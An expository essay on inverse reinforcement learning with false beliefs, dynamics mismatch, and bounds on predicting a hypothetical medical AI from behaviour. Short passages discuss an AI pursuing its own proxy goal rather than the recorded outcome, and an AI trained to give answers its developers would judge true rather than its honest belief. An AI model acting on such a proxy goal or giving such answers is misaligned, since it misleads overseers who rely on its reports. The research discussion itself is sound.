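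BM-IRL and RM-IRL outperformed the other methods in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best method in two more. In the ninth, which used HalfCheetah, ML-IRL was clearly better. Wei and colleagues think the transitions in that setting covered too little of the expert's behaviour, which made the worst-case dynamics too pessimistic. BM-IRL outperformed RM-IRL in seven settings but was less stable, sometimes alternating between near-optimal and mediocre performance during training.

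These results support the algorithms more than the explanation for their success. The baseline scores came from the paper that introduced ML-IRL, which four of the same researchers wrote. ML-IRL also differs from the new algorithms in ways other than its assumptions about beliefs. All nine settings gave accuracy 100 times the weight of the worst-case adjustment, so the MuJoCo results don't show how performance changes with the strength of the prior.

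### A good policy can come with the wrong beliefs

The MuJoCo scores measure how well the learned policy controls the body, not whether $\tilde P$ matches what the expert believes. In the grid test, Wei and colleagues gave the expert no false beliefs, so a prior that favours accuracy had an advantage.

The worst-case argument is a reason not to read $\tilde P$ as what the expert believes. In the drug example, the method infers that the doctor thinks drug C fails, but she may never have heard of C, or the hospital may not stock it. The inferred belief is still useful for keeping the policy cautious.

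Correctly inferred beliefs can also produce a bad policy. If the analyst infers that the aggressive doctor believes the drug has only a quarter of its true effect, a policy that plans with that belief will undertreat patients just as she does. To help the patients, the analyst should combine the doctor's real weights with the drug's true effects. BM-IRL uses the same $\tilde P$ to explain the expert and to plan for the learner, which makes sense only when the expert is nearly right. Wei and colleagues leave finding priors suited to biased people to future work.

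### An expert in a different environment

An expert may also plan with different dynamics from the analyst's because the expert's environment really is different. For example, an autonomous car may have to learn from someone driving another model of car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. The expert knows the dynamics of its own environment, $P^E$, while the learner has to act in an environment with dynamics $P^L$.

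They measure the mismatch by the largest difference for any state and action:

$$d(P^L, P^E) = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|P^L(s' \mid s,a) - P^E(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

This is 0 for identical dynamics and at most 2. The learner knows how often the expert visits each state and looks for a policy that visits the states equally often in its own environment. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy it would learn from an expert in the learner's environment, and $\pi_2$ the one it learns from the expert in the other environment. If the reward $R$ depends only on the state, then in the learner's environment

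$$\big|V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(P^L, P^E).$$

A learner who visits each state as often as the expert does earns the same reward. So $\pi_1$ achieves the best possible value in the learner's environment, and $\pi_2$ does so in the expert's. These values must be close if the environments are similar.

The bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that tiny errors in the dynamics can lead to very large errors in the reward. Viano and colleagues bound the loss from using one learned policy in one environment, while Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. A badly wrong reward can still produce a good policy in the environment where the learner inferred it.

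Viano and colleagues give an example with two final states, a good one with reward 1 at every step and a bad one with reward $-1$. The expert's best action leads to the good state with probability $1-\epsilon$ and to the bad one with probability $\epsilon$. In the learner's environment, the same action always leads to the good state. To match the expert's visits, the learner has to choose the bad state on purpose with probability $\epsilon$.

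With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner earns 7.2 instead of 9, a loss of 1.8. The bound allows a loss of 18, the largest possible in this example. The example does show a loss proportional to the mismatch, but at this discount factor the bound, which Viano and colleagues call tight, is ten times the actual loss.

The robust algorithm trains the learner against an opponent who takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the worst available move. The learner and the opponent together must match the expert's visits. In the example, an opponent who takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the expert's visits to the bad state, so the learner can always choose the good one and the loss disappears. However, the robust algorithm's general guarantee is weaker than the standard method's, because it adds $2(1-\alpha)|R|_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound.

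In tests on grids, the standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed closer to the best possible performance. The robust method was sometimes slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise. The main comparisons used the best-performing value of $\alpha$ for each environment, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance. Viano and colleagues suggest setting $1-\alpha$ to half the estimated mismatch.

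The mathematics resembles that of false beliefs because, in both cases, the expert's policy is optimal for dynamics that differ from the learner's. The bounds also use the same fact, that a small change in the dynamics can change a policy's value only by a limited amount. But we can't simply replace $P^E$ with $\tilde P$ in Viano and colleagues' theorem, because their expert's actions have the effects that the expert planned for, whereas a mistaken doctor plans with $\tilde P$ and her patients respond according to $P$.

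Suppose one doctor undertreats because she underestimates a drug, and another works in a hospital where the drug really is less effective. They may make the same decisions, but a good trial in the first doctor's hospital should change only hers. We could learn the dynamics the second doctor plans with from his patients' outcomes. Outcomes for the first doctor's patients would show only that the drug works better than her decisions suggest.

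## A medical AI that knows the effects of its own decisions

An agent can know the effects of its actions in one environment and still be hard to predict in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, shows this with a hypothetical medical AI that knows exactly how its treatments affect its patients. An observer knows this, knows what the AI is trying to achieve and has unlimited records. But if the patients start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure, the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will consider best.

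In the example of the doctor who underestimates a drug, the doctor's beliefs were false and the analyst didn't know her goals. Here the observer knows the AI's goal, and the AI is right about its own treatments. The observer doesn't know only what the AI believes about conditions it hasn't encountered.

### Rules, hidden factors and interventions

Bellot and colleagues describe both the world and the AI's beliefs with structural causal models. Such a model has hidden factors, each with a probability distribution, and a rule that computes each other variable from the hidden factors and other variables. For example, suppose half of a group of patients have an infection. A patient's temperature is 39°C with the infection and 37°C without it, and a thermometer displays the temperature. Infection is the hidden factor, and the temperature and the thermometer reading each have a rule.

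An intervention, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines it, replaces a variable's usual mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If a nurse dips the thermometer in hot water until it reads 39, the reading no longer depends on the patient. Researchers write this as $do(\text{reading} = 39)$, and it differs from seeing a reading of 39 in the ordinary way:

$$P(\text{infected} \mid \text{reading} = 39) = 1, \qquad P(\text{infected} \mid do(\text{reading} = 39)) = 0.5.$$

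The potential outcomes in counterfactual IRL fit into the same framework. $Y[a]$ is the outcome that the model gives after the intervention $do(a)$.

Let $M$ be the true model of the environment and $\tilde M$ the AI's world model, which covers the same variables but may have different rules. A belief is any statement about probabilities that follows from $\tilde M$. The AI believes that a treatment works 80% of the time if, in $\tilde M$, giving the treatment leads to recovery with a probability of 0.8. The AI chooses the decision $d$ with the highest expected utility $Y$ in its world model, given the context $c$ that it can see:

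$$\arg\max_d\; \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid do(d), c].$$

Bellot and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a belief as a useful way to describe behaviour, so they don't claim that the AI stores such a model anywhere. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps us predict the bear's behaviour whatever is going on in its head.

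### Grounding

An AI is grounded in an environment if it is right about what its own decisions do there:

$$\tilde P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

$V$ stands for all the variables in the model, and $P_d$ is their joint distribution when the decision is $d$. Bellot and colleagues think grounding may be a reasonable assumption for an AI that learned by reinforcement learning in that environment.

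Counterfactual IRL makes a similar assumption, that the doctor is right about the average outcome of every treatment after every history. Grounding requires the whole distribution to be right, including how often patients with a certain blood pressure recover. A doctor who thinks a drug is only a quarter as effective as it really is violates both assumptions.

Counterfactual IRL uses the assumption to infer an unknown reward. Bellot and colleagues take the utility as known, since the records contain $Y$ itself, and use the assumption to study what the AI believes about situations outside the records.

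Neither assumption covers changes that the agent doesn't make. The medical AI chooses treatments, not blood pressures, so it can be grounded and still be wrong about what would happen if another drug controlled everyone's blood pressure. An analyst who inferred a doctor's weights perfectly would have the same difficulty predicting her decisions about patients on the other drug, because the weights don't show how she expects those patients to respond.

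### Five types of patient

The AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, $Z$, is at level 0 or level 1, and $Y = 1$ means that the patient recovers. A hidden factor, $U$, covers everything else that matters, such as the patient's fitness and attitude to health. It divides the patients into five equally common types:

| Patient type ($U$) | Blood pressure ($Z$) | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
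|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so an AI that can't see blood pressure gives everyone treatment 1. Among patients at blood pressure level 1, treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half. At level 0, each treatment cures a third.

Now suppose that every patient takes a second drug, which sets blood pressure to level 1. The AI will not necessarily expect treatment 1 to work better than before, because patients whose blood pressure is naturally at level 1 may differ from the others in ways that affect how they respond. This is confounding again, since the hidden type influences both blood pressure and recovery.

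Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, called A and B here, that both produce the table above. They differ in what happens to each type of patient when the second drug sets blood pressure to level 1:

| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
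| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovery rate | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. They differ for the other three types because no record shows such a patient at level 1. An AI would give treatment 1 with model A and treatment 0 with model B. Both are grounded, and more records of the same kind could never distinguish them.

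In the example, model A is also the true model of the environment. An AI with model B would therefore switch to a treatment that cures 20% of patients when the other would have cured 80%, even though it had been right about every treatment it gave before the second drug arrived.

### Ruling out a treatment

Bellot and colleagues call the difference in expected utility between two decisions, according to the AI's own world model, the preference gap. When something sets $Z$ to $z$, the gap is

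$$\Delta_{d > d^*} = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid do(z), do(d), c] - \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid do(z), do(d^*), c].$$

The AI prefers $d$ if the gap is positive and $d^*$ if it is negative. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between $-1$ and 1. The gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.6 in model A and $-0.4$ in model B.

The observer can rule out a decision if it isn't the best choice in any world model that fits the records and the grounding assumption. The AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With two treatments these are equivalent, but with ten the observer might be able to rule out only the most dangerous one, which would still be a useful guarantee.

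To find out whether we can rule out a treatment, we need the smallest gap that any valid world model allows. The calculation is short if the AI sees nothing about the patient before deciding. Let $Y[d,z]$ be the outcome with treatment $d$ when something sets blood pressure to $z$. The patients who recover are either patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway or patients who wouldn't:

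$$\tilde P(Y[d,z] = 1) = P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + \tilde P(Y[d,z] = 1,\, Z \neq z).$$

Grounding gives us the first term on the right, because setting a patient's blood pressure to the level it already has changes nothing. The records put no limit on the other term, which could be anything from zero to the share of patients with a different blood pressure. So

$$P_d(Z=z, Y=1) \;\le\; \tilde P(Y[d,z]=1) \;\le\; P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + 1 - P_d(Z=z).$$

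In the example, 40% of patients have level 1 and recover with treatment 1, and 60% have level 0. The AI may therefore expect treatment 1 to cure anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients on the second drug. For treatment 0, the range is 20% to 80%.

The gap in favour of $d$ is smallest when $d$ cures as few patients as possible and $d^*$ as many as possible:

$$\min \Delta_{d>d^*} = P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=z, Y=0) - 1.$$

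For treatment 1 over treatment 0, this is $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$, which equals the gap in model B. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is $0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8$. Both numbers are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment. The records still narrow the possible range of the gap in favour of treatment 1, from between $-1$ and $1$ to between $-0.4$ and $0.8$.

The formula also shows when prediction is possible. Suppose the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, and a share $p$ of patients have level 1 naturally. We can rule out treatment 0 if treatment 1's cure rate among these patients is higher by more than $(1-p)/p$. If 80% of patients have level 1, the difference must be more than 25 percentage points, and if 60% do, more than about 67. In the example only 40% do, so we couldn't rule out treatment 0 even if treatment 1 cured every patient at level 1 and treatment 0 cured none of them.

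These bounds adapt a technique from statistics. James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990 showed how to bound the effect of a treatment even when there may be hidden confounders. Bellot and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound what an agent believes about an effect.

### When the AI can see more about the patient

Theorem 1 extends the bound to an AI that sees some context $c$ before it decides. Among patients who receive treatment $d$, let $q_d$ be the share with context $c$ and blood pressure $z$, $r_d$ the share who have both and recover, and $m_d$ the share with a different blood pressure. A grounded AI is weakly predictable when something sets $Z$ to $z$ if and only if, for some pair of decisions $d$ and $d^*$,

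$$\frac{r_d}{q_d + m_d} > \frac{r_{d^*} + m_{d^*}}{q_{d^*} + m_{d^*}}.$$

The smallest gap is the left side minus the right side. The numerators are the earlier limits on recovery, restricted to patients with the context $c$. The denominators are there because the intervention may also change the context.

Suppose that 80% of patients have level 1, that treatment 1 cures 90% of them and treatment 0 cures 20%, and that half of them have a fever. Fever makes no difference to how well either treatment works. Without any context, the smallest gap is $0.72 + 0.64 - 1 = 0.36$, so we can rule out treatment 0. For an AI that sees a patient with a fever, the smallest gap is

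$$\frac{0.36}{0.6} - \frac{0.08 + 0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.13.$$

The gap is smaller because the AI might believe that the second drug gives a fever to everyone whose blood pressure it changes. Those patients would then make up a third of all feverish patients, and the records contain nothing about how they would respond. If only an eighth of the level 1 patients had a fever, that share would rise to two thirds, and the smallest gap would fall to $-0.43$. We could then no longer predict what the AI would do for a feverish patient.

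The "only if" holds because, whenever the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct a world model that fits all the records and makes $d^*$ at least as good as $d$. A cleverer analysis of the same data therefore wouldn't help unless it added assumptions.

### What the AI's own choices add

None of these formulas contains the AI's choices. $P_d$ describes what happens to patients who receive treatment $d$. A hospital could estimate it from a randomised trial that didn't involve the AI, and the bounds would be the same. The bounds come from the outcomes and the assumption that the AI knows them, whereas the IRL methods in earlier sections learn from what the agent prefers.

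Knowing which treatment the AI preferred before the second drug arrived would add no information, because the assumptions already determine that preference. A grounded AI that wants patients to recover, and can't see their blood pressure, has to choose the treatment that cures 60% over the one that cures 40%. If it chose the other one, it would violate an assumption, either because it isn't grounded or because it is pursuing something other than $Y$.

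The AI's choices do matter in practice if the records come only from its own patients, because the observer can't estimate both $P_0$ and $P_1$ unless the AI has tried both treatments in every context. This is the overlap assumption again. Bellot and colleagues suggest that an AI might satisfy it by exploring for a while before it settles on a policy.

A choice made under new conditions would be much more informative. If we saw the AI give treatment 0 to patients on the second drug, we could rule out model A. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that an observer can extract a predictive world model from the policy of an agent that handles a wide enough range of goals. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent lacks such competence, an incorrect model can explain its policy as well as the true one.

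### Learning from several environments

Theorem 2 is about an AI grounded in more than one environment. Suppose a new ward will control both blood pressure and blood sugar. The AI has worked in one ward that controls only blood pressure and another that controls only blood sugar, and it knows the effects of its treatments in both wards.

Each ward gives a range for how well a treatment would work with both variables under control. The observer can take the highest lower limit for one treatment and the lowest upper limit for the other, even if they come from different wards. Here is an invented example:

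| Ward | Treatment 1 cures at least | Treatment 0 cures at most | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure controlled | 60% | 65% | −0.05 |
| Blood sugar controlled | 45% | 50% | −0.05 |
| Both wards together | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |

We can rule out treatment 0 only by using both wards together. Adding another environment can narrow the range but never widen it, so it never makes the AI less predictable. Bellot and colleagues state that their condition is exact for any number of environments, though in their proof they construct the necessary world model only for two.

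A ward like this helps because it controls one of the variables that the new ward will control. If nobody controls either variable and patients respond in the same way everywhere, a hundred hospitals give the observer no more information than one.

### A change that nobody specifies

We often know that a new hospital's patients will differ, but not why. Theorem 3 covers an AI that learns that blood pressure will arise in a different way, but not how. The preference gap can then take any value from $-1$ to 1, whatever the records contain.

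The table of five patient types shows why. The AI might believe that everyone in the new hospital has the opposite blood pressure from before. Grounding determines what happens to each type of patient only at their original level, which for type 1 is level 1. So the AI could expect treatment 1 to fail for everyone and treatment 0 to cure everyone, or the reverse. When the second drug set everybody to level 1, the 40% of patients who were already at level 1 kept the bounds from being completely uninformative, but an unspecified change might leave no patients at their original level.

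Theorem 4 adds information about how common each context is in the new population. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the AI from mainly young patients, 40% of whom have level 1 blood pressure, to older patients, 90% of whom do. The AI sees each patient's blood pressure and knows both percentages.

The ranges we already have give the bound for a patient at level 1. If everyone had level 1, treatment 1 would fail for at most 60% of patients. In the older population, 90 of every 100 patients have level 1, so treatment 1 must cure at least $90 - 60 = 30$ of those 90, a recovery rate of at least a third. Treatment 0 would cure at most 80 of the 90, or 89%. The smallest possible difference in recovery rate, treatment 1 minus treatment 0, is therefore $0.33 - 0.89 \approx -0.56$, which the paper gives as $-0.55$.

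In the notation used for Theorem 1, the general formula is

$$\Delta_{d>d^*} \ge 1 - \frac{r_{d^*} + (q_d - r_d) + 2m_d}{s},$$

where $s$ is how common the context is in the new population. This is a rearrangement of the version in the paper's appendix. The main text has the wrong sign on two terms, which would make the gap in the example $-1.44$, lower than any gap can be.

For treatment 0 over treatment 1, the formula gives $-1$, which provides no information. Bellot and colleagues say that this bound isn't always as tight as it could be, and here we can improve it. The formula allows treatment 1 to cure 100 patients out of 90, which is impossible. If we cap its recovery rate at 100%, the smallest possible gap rises to $0.11 - 1 = -0.89$, but we still can't rule out either treatment.

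The calculation assumes that older patients differ from younger ones only in how their blood pressure arises. If age also changes how well the treatments work at a given blood pressure, the AI's beliefs about older patients could lie outside these bounds.

### Worst cases and real systems

The bounds cover every world model that fits the records, including very strange ones. A smallest gap of $-0.4$ means that the AI could prefer treatment 0, but not that it is likely to. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation, and contrast their approach with work that gives each theory of the environment a probability. An observer willing to say which world models an AI is likely to learn could make more precise predictions, but would have to defend that judgement.

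The bounds also assume unlimited data and models without loops. Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important. Treating a long illness involves such feedback. An analyst could avoid the loop by using separate variables for each week's condition and treatment, but the records would then have to cover many more combinations.

Some AI systems may not choose by expected utility. A developer might train the medical AI never to take an action that counts as harmful, however good its expected outcome, and the preference gap would then not predict its choice. The assumptions of grounding and known utility can also hold only approximately, and Bellot and colleagues derive looser bounds for such cases. They also derive bounds on how fair or harmful the AI believes its decisions to be.

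An AI may also have information that it doesn't act on. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves through a grid world described in text, where the researchers know the true state and the best action. It reports evidence of a gap between what the agent represents about its situation and what it does. Even if researchers looked inside a medical AI and found accurate information about every treatment, this wouldn't establish that the AI was grounded in the sense the theorems require, because the world model in the theorems is the one that accounts for the AI's decisions.

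We could ask the AI which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because what an AI says may not match what it will do. Everitt and Richens returned to honest answers a year later as co-authors of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the problem of training an AI to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe.

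The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about the measurements and reward the correct ones, but nobody has measured sunshine. The AI may learn to report its own best guess, or it may learn to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, both kinds of AI give the same answers and earn the same rewards. The two kinds can give different answers later, on questions where the AI knows better than its developers.

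Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even when all the feedback during training is correct. So a medical AI's good record on questions we can check doesn't guarantee an honest answer about the second drug. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely, and it doesn't apply to methods that examine the AI's internal workings.

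## The same medical AI with looser links between belief and fact

The medical AI has exactly correct beliefs about what its treatments do, always chooses the one it considers best, and aims for the same recoveries that the hospital records. A real system is unlikely to meet any of these conditions perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot and colleagues relax these conditions one at a time and recalculate how far an observer can predict the AI's choices.

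Under the exact assumptions, the smallest preference gap for patients on the second drug was $-0.4$ for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and $-0.8$ for the reverse, so the observer couldn't rule out either treatment. Weaker assumptions can't increase either gap, so to see their effect we also need a ward where the observer can rule out a treatment under the exact assumptions. In one of the earlier examples, 80% of patients have blood pressure level 1, treatment 1 cures 90% of them and treatment 0 cures 20%. The smallest gap there is 0.36, which rules out treatment 0. I'll call this the predictable ward.

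### Beliefs that are nearly right

An AI is approximately grounded if its beliefs about each decision lie within a set distance $\delta$ of the truth:

$$\psi(\tilde P_d, P_d) \le \delta \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

The observer chooses the measure of distance, $\psi$. Bellot and colleagues use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the AI's probability for any event and the probability in the records. With $\delta = 0.1$, the AI can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points about the share of patients who recover, who have level 1, or who both have level 1 and recover. It can't make larger errors, such as believing that treatment 1 cures 45% of patients when it really cures 60%. Approximate grounding rules out these larger errors and treats all smaller ones alike, whereas a prior on accuracy only makes the larger errors improbable.

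To estimate the new bounds, Bellot and colleagues draw random sets of beliefs close to the truth, discard those more than 0.1 away from it, and take the smallest gap among the rest. This gives bounds of $-0.55$ and $-0.88$.

We can find the exact values by hand. The smallest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

$$\tilde P_1(Z=1, Y=1) + \tilde P_0(Z=1, Y=0) - 1.$$

The true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. With a distance of 0.1, each can fall by 0.1 in the AI's beliefs, so the smallest gap is $0.3 + 0.1 - 1 = -0.6$. In the other direction, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0. The first can fall to 0.1 and the second can't fall, so the smallest gap is $0.1 + 0 - 1 = -0.9$.

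The sampled figures are therefore slightly too high. To reach the minimum, the AI's whole error has to fall on one particular combination of blood pressure and outcome, and a random draw almost always spreads some of it over the others. For $-0.6$, this has to happen for both treatments at once, which may be why the sampling misses that value by more. (Some researchers define the distance as twice as large. The exact minima would then be $-0.5$ and $-0.85$, and the sampled values would be impossible, so this can't be the definition in use.)

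Relying on sampling is unsafe because the smallest gap it finds is never below the true minimum and may be above it. An observer could therefore rule out a treatment that the AI might choose. A linear program would find the exact minimum here.

An AI with a gap of $-0.6$ may not look mistaken, because it can treat ordinary patients just as a perfectly grounded AI would. It could believe that 30% of patients have level 1 instead of 40%, and still be right that treatment 1 cures 60% of patients overall and treatment 0 cures 40%. It would then give ordinary patients treatment 1.

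An error of $\delta$ lowers the smallest gap by up to $2\delta$ when the AI sees nothing about the patient before deciding. In the predictable ward, the gap falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the prediction still holds for any $\delta$ below 0.18.

### An AI that ignores small differences

People often don't bother to choose between two options that are almost equally good, and an AI may not either. Bellot and colleagues model this with a threshold, $\lambda$. The AI reliably avoids a decision only if some alternative is better by more than $\lambda$, so the observer can rule out $d^*$ only when

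$$\min \Delta_{d > d^*} > \lambda.$$

This doesn't change the bounds of $-0.4$ and $-0.8$, but it raises the threshold they have to meet. In the predictable ward, the observer can still rule out treatment 0 if $\lambda$ is below 0.36.

The noisy-choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning would give a weaker guarantee. With $\beta = 5$ and a gap of 0.36, the AI would still choose the worse treatment about 14% of the time. The rule gives every decision a nonzero probability, so the observer can conclude that a choice is unlikely but can't rule it out.

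We can learn something about $\lambda$ from the AI's past choices. Among ordinary patients in the original example, treatment 1 is better by 0.2. If the AI has finished exploring and still gives some of them treatment 0, then $\lambda$ must be at least 0.2. If it always gives treatment 1, we learn less, because it could have settled on the better treatment by luck.

### An AI with a goal of its own

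The hospital records a biomarker, $Y$, which shows whether the patient has recovered. But the AI may have learned to pursue its own concept of recovery, $Y^*$, which usually agreed with the biomarker during training. Bellot and colleagues call this approximate inner alignment. It brings back the problem that counterfactual IRL was meant to solve, since the observer no longer knows the AI's goal.

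If nothing links $Y^*$ to $Y$, the smallest gap is $-1$ in both directions and the records are useless. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that when the biomarker shows recovery, the AI usually agrees:

$$P_d(Y^* = 1 \mid Y = 1, Z = z) \ge \alpha.$$

The smallest gap is then

$$\min \Delta_{d > d^*} = \alpha\, P_d(Z=z, Y=1) - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, this gives $0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64$ for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and $0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82$ for treatment 0 over treatment 1.

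The 10% disagreement accounts for only a small part of the fall from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$, since the gap would be $-0.6$ even with $\alpha = 1$. Most of the fall occurs because the assumption covers only patients who recover and leaves open how the AI regards the others. The AI might count everyone who gets treatment 0 as a success, whether or not they get better.

For the same reason, we can never rule out a treatment under this assumption. A probability multiplied by $\alpha$ is at most 1, so the formula can't give a positive number whatever the records contain. In the predictable ward it gives $0.9 \times 0.72 - 1 \approx -0.35$, so the earlier prediction no longer follows. The AI's preferences remain bounded, as Bellot and colleagues say, but this kind of bound doesn't guarantee safety.

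The natural remedy is to assume agreement in both directions, so that the AI also recognises at least 90% of failures as failures. The formula becomes

$$\min \Delta_{d>d^*} = \alpha\,\big[P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=z, Y=0)\big] - 1.$$

The original example then gives $-0.46$ and $-0.82$, and the predictable ward gives 0.22, so the observer can again rule out treatment 0. An observer would learn more from checking how an AI scores a few failed treatments than from checking how it scores many successful ones.

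But small allowances add up quickly. Suppose the AI in the predictable ward has beliefs that are off by 0.1 and a goal that agrees with the biomarker 90% of the time in both directions. The smallest gap is then $0.9 \times (0.62 + 0.54) - 1 \approx 0.04$. If the AI also ignores differences of 5 percentage points, the observer can't predict anything.

### Knowing what causes what

An observer who knows something about the causes of recovery can limit the confounding that makes the bounds so wide. Bellot and colleagues consider a recorded variable $W$ that accounts for all of it:

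$$P_{d,z}(y \mid w) = P_d(y \mid w, z).$$

The left side is what happens when something sets blood pressure to $z$, and the right side is what the records show for patients who already had that level. The two are equal within each group defined by $W$.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this improves the bounds but give no numbers, so the following example is invented. Let $W$ be whether a patient has a fever. In the original example, 40% of patients have level 1. Suppose half of these patients have a fever, and treatment 0 cures 25% of those with a fever and 75% of those without. Treatment 1 cures everyone at level 1, as before.

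The AI must now expect treatment 1 to cure every patient on the second drug. For treatment 0, the only unknown is how many patients on the second drug will have a fever. In the records, 20 of every 100 patients have both level 1 and a fever, and anywhere from none to all of the 60 without level 1 might have a fever. The share with a fever is therefore between 20% and 80%, and treatment 0 cures between 35% and 65% of patients. Without the assumption about fever, the range for treatment 0's cure rate was 20% to 80%.

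The smallest advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 rises from $-0.4$ to $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. No other change considered here makes the AI in the original example predictable.

But the AI has to share the assumption. The AI with model B doesn't share it and would give treatment 0, even though it is perfectly grounded. The assumption can also be false. In model A, the true model in the original example, treatment 1 cures only 80% of patients on the second drug, so fever can't account for all the confounding there. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the AI about the causal structure so that it can update its world model, but this works only if the AI accepts the information.

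### Does the AI believe it is being fair?

Bellot and colleagues raise the possibility that people might one day hold AI systems morally accountable for unfairness and harm. That would make it important to know what an AI believed about its decisions when it made them.

One definition of fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares a person's outcome with the outcome the same person would have had as a member of another group. Let $z_0$ be the person's own group and $z_1$ the other. The counterfactual fairness gap of a decision is

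$$\Upsilon(d, c) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y[d, z_1] \mid z_0, c] - \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y[d] \mid z_0, c].$$

In a hypothetical ward with as many men as women, 80% of each have a fever. A treatment cures 90% of the men with a fever and 30% of the women with one. The gap for these women is the cure rate the AI thinks they would have had as men, minus their actual cure rate of 30%. Grounding fixes the actual rate but doesn't constrain the counterfactual one, so the gap can be anywhere from $-0.3$ to $0.7$.

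The interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the AI believes its decision is unfair, or even that it believes the decision is close to fair. The blood pressure case was easier because the second drug left some patients at their natural level, and the records showed how those patients responded. The fairness gap concerns only people in group $z_0$, and the records never show any of them in group $z_1$.

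Another definition, direct discrimination, compares what would happen to the whole population if something fixed everyone's group and every other variable that matters:

$$\Psi(d,c) = \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y[d, z_1, c]] - \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y[d, z_0, c]].$$

Here the records help, because some people already have the right group and context. The bounds are

$$P_d(z_1, c, Y{=}1) + P_d(z_0, c, Y{=}0) - 1 \;\le\; \Psi \;\le\; 1 - P_d(z_1, c, Y{=}0) - P_d(z_0, c, Y{=}1).$$

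With women as $z_0$ and fever as the context, they give a range from $0.36 + 0.28 - 1 = -0.36$ to $1 - 0.04 - 0.12 = 0.84$, so the AI can't believe that being a man directly lowers the chance of recovery by more than 36 percentage points.

Bellot and colleagues say that behaviour does bound direct discrimination, unlike the counterfactual gap, but the bound is loose. The new interval's width is 2 minus the share of people in the context, so it is always at least 1, and the interval always includes zero. The observer can rule out strong discrimination in one direction but can't show that the AI believes there is any.

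### Does the AI believe it is doing harm?

A decision harms a patient, on the account that Bellot and colleagues use, if the patient would have been better off under some baseline decision $d_0$. When the outcome is simply recovery or no recovery, the expected harm of a decision $d$ is the share of patients who would recover under the baseline but not under $d$:

$$\Omega(d, d_0) = \tilde P(Y[d_0] = 1,\; Y[d] = 0).$$

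Write $p$ for the cure rate of $d$ and $p_0$ for the cure rate of the baseline. Theorem 6 in the paper gives these bounds:

$$\max\{0,\; p + p_0 - 1\} \;\le\; \Omega \;\le\; \min\{p,\; p_0\}.$$

The printed bounds can't be right. A decision compared with itself harms nobody, because no patient can both recover and not recover under the same decision. But if the decision's cure rate is 60%, the printed lower bound is $0.6 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$, which would imply that the decision harms at least a fifth of patients.

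The correct bounds follow from the definition. Everyone whom $d$ harms would recover under the baseline, so their share is at most $p_0$. None of them recovers under $d$, so it is also at most $1 - p$. And of the patients who would recover under the baseline, at most a share $p$ of the population can recover under $d$ as well, so $d$ harms at least $p_0 - p$:

$$\max\{0,\; p_0 - p\} \;\le\; \Omega \;\le\; \min\{p_0,\; 1 - p\}.$$

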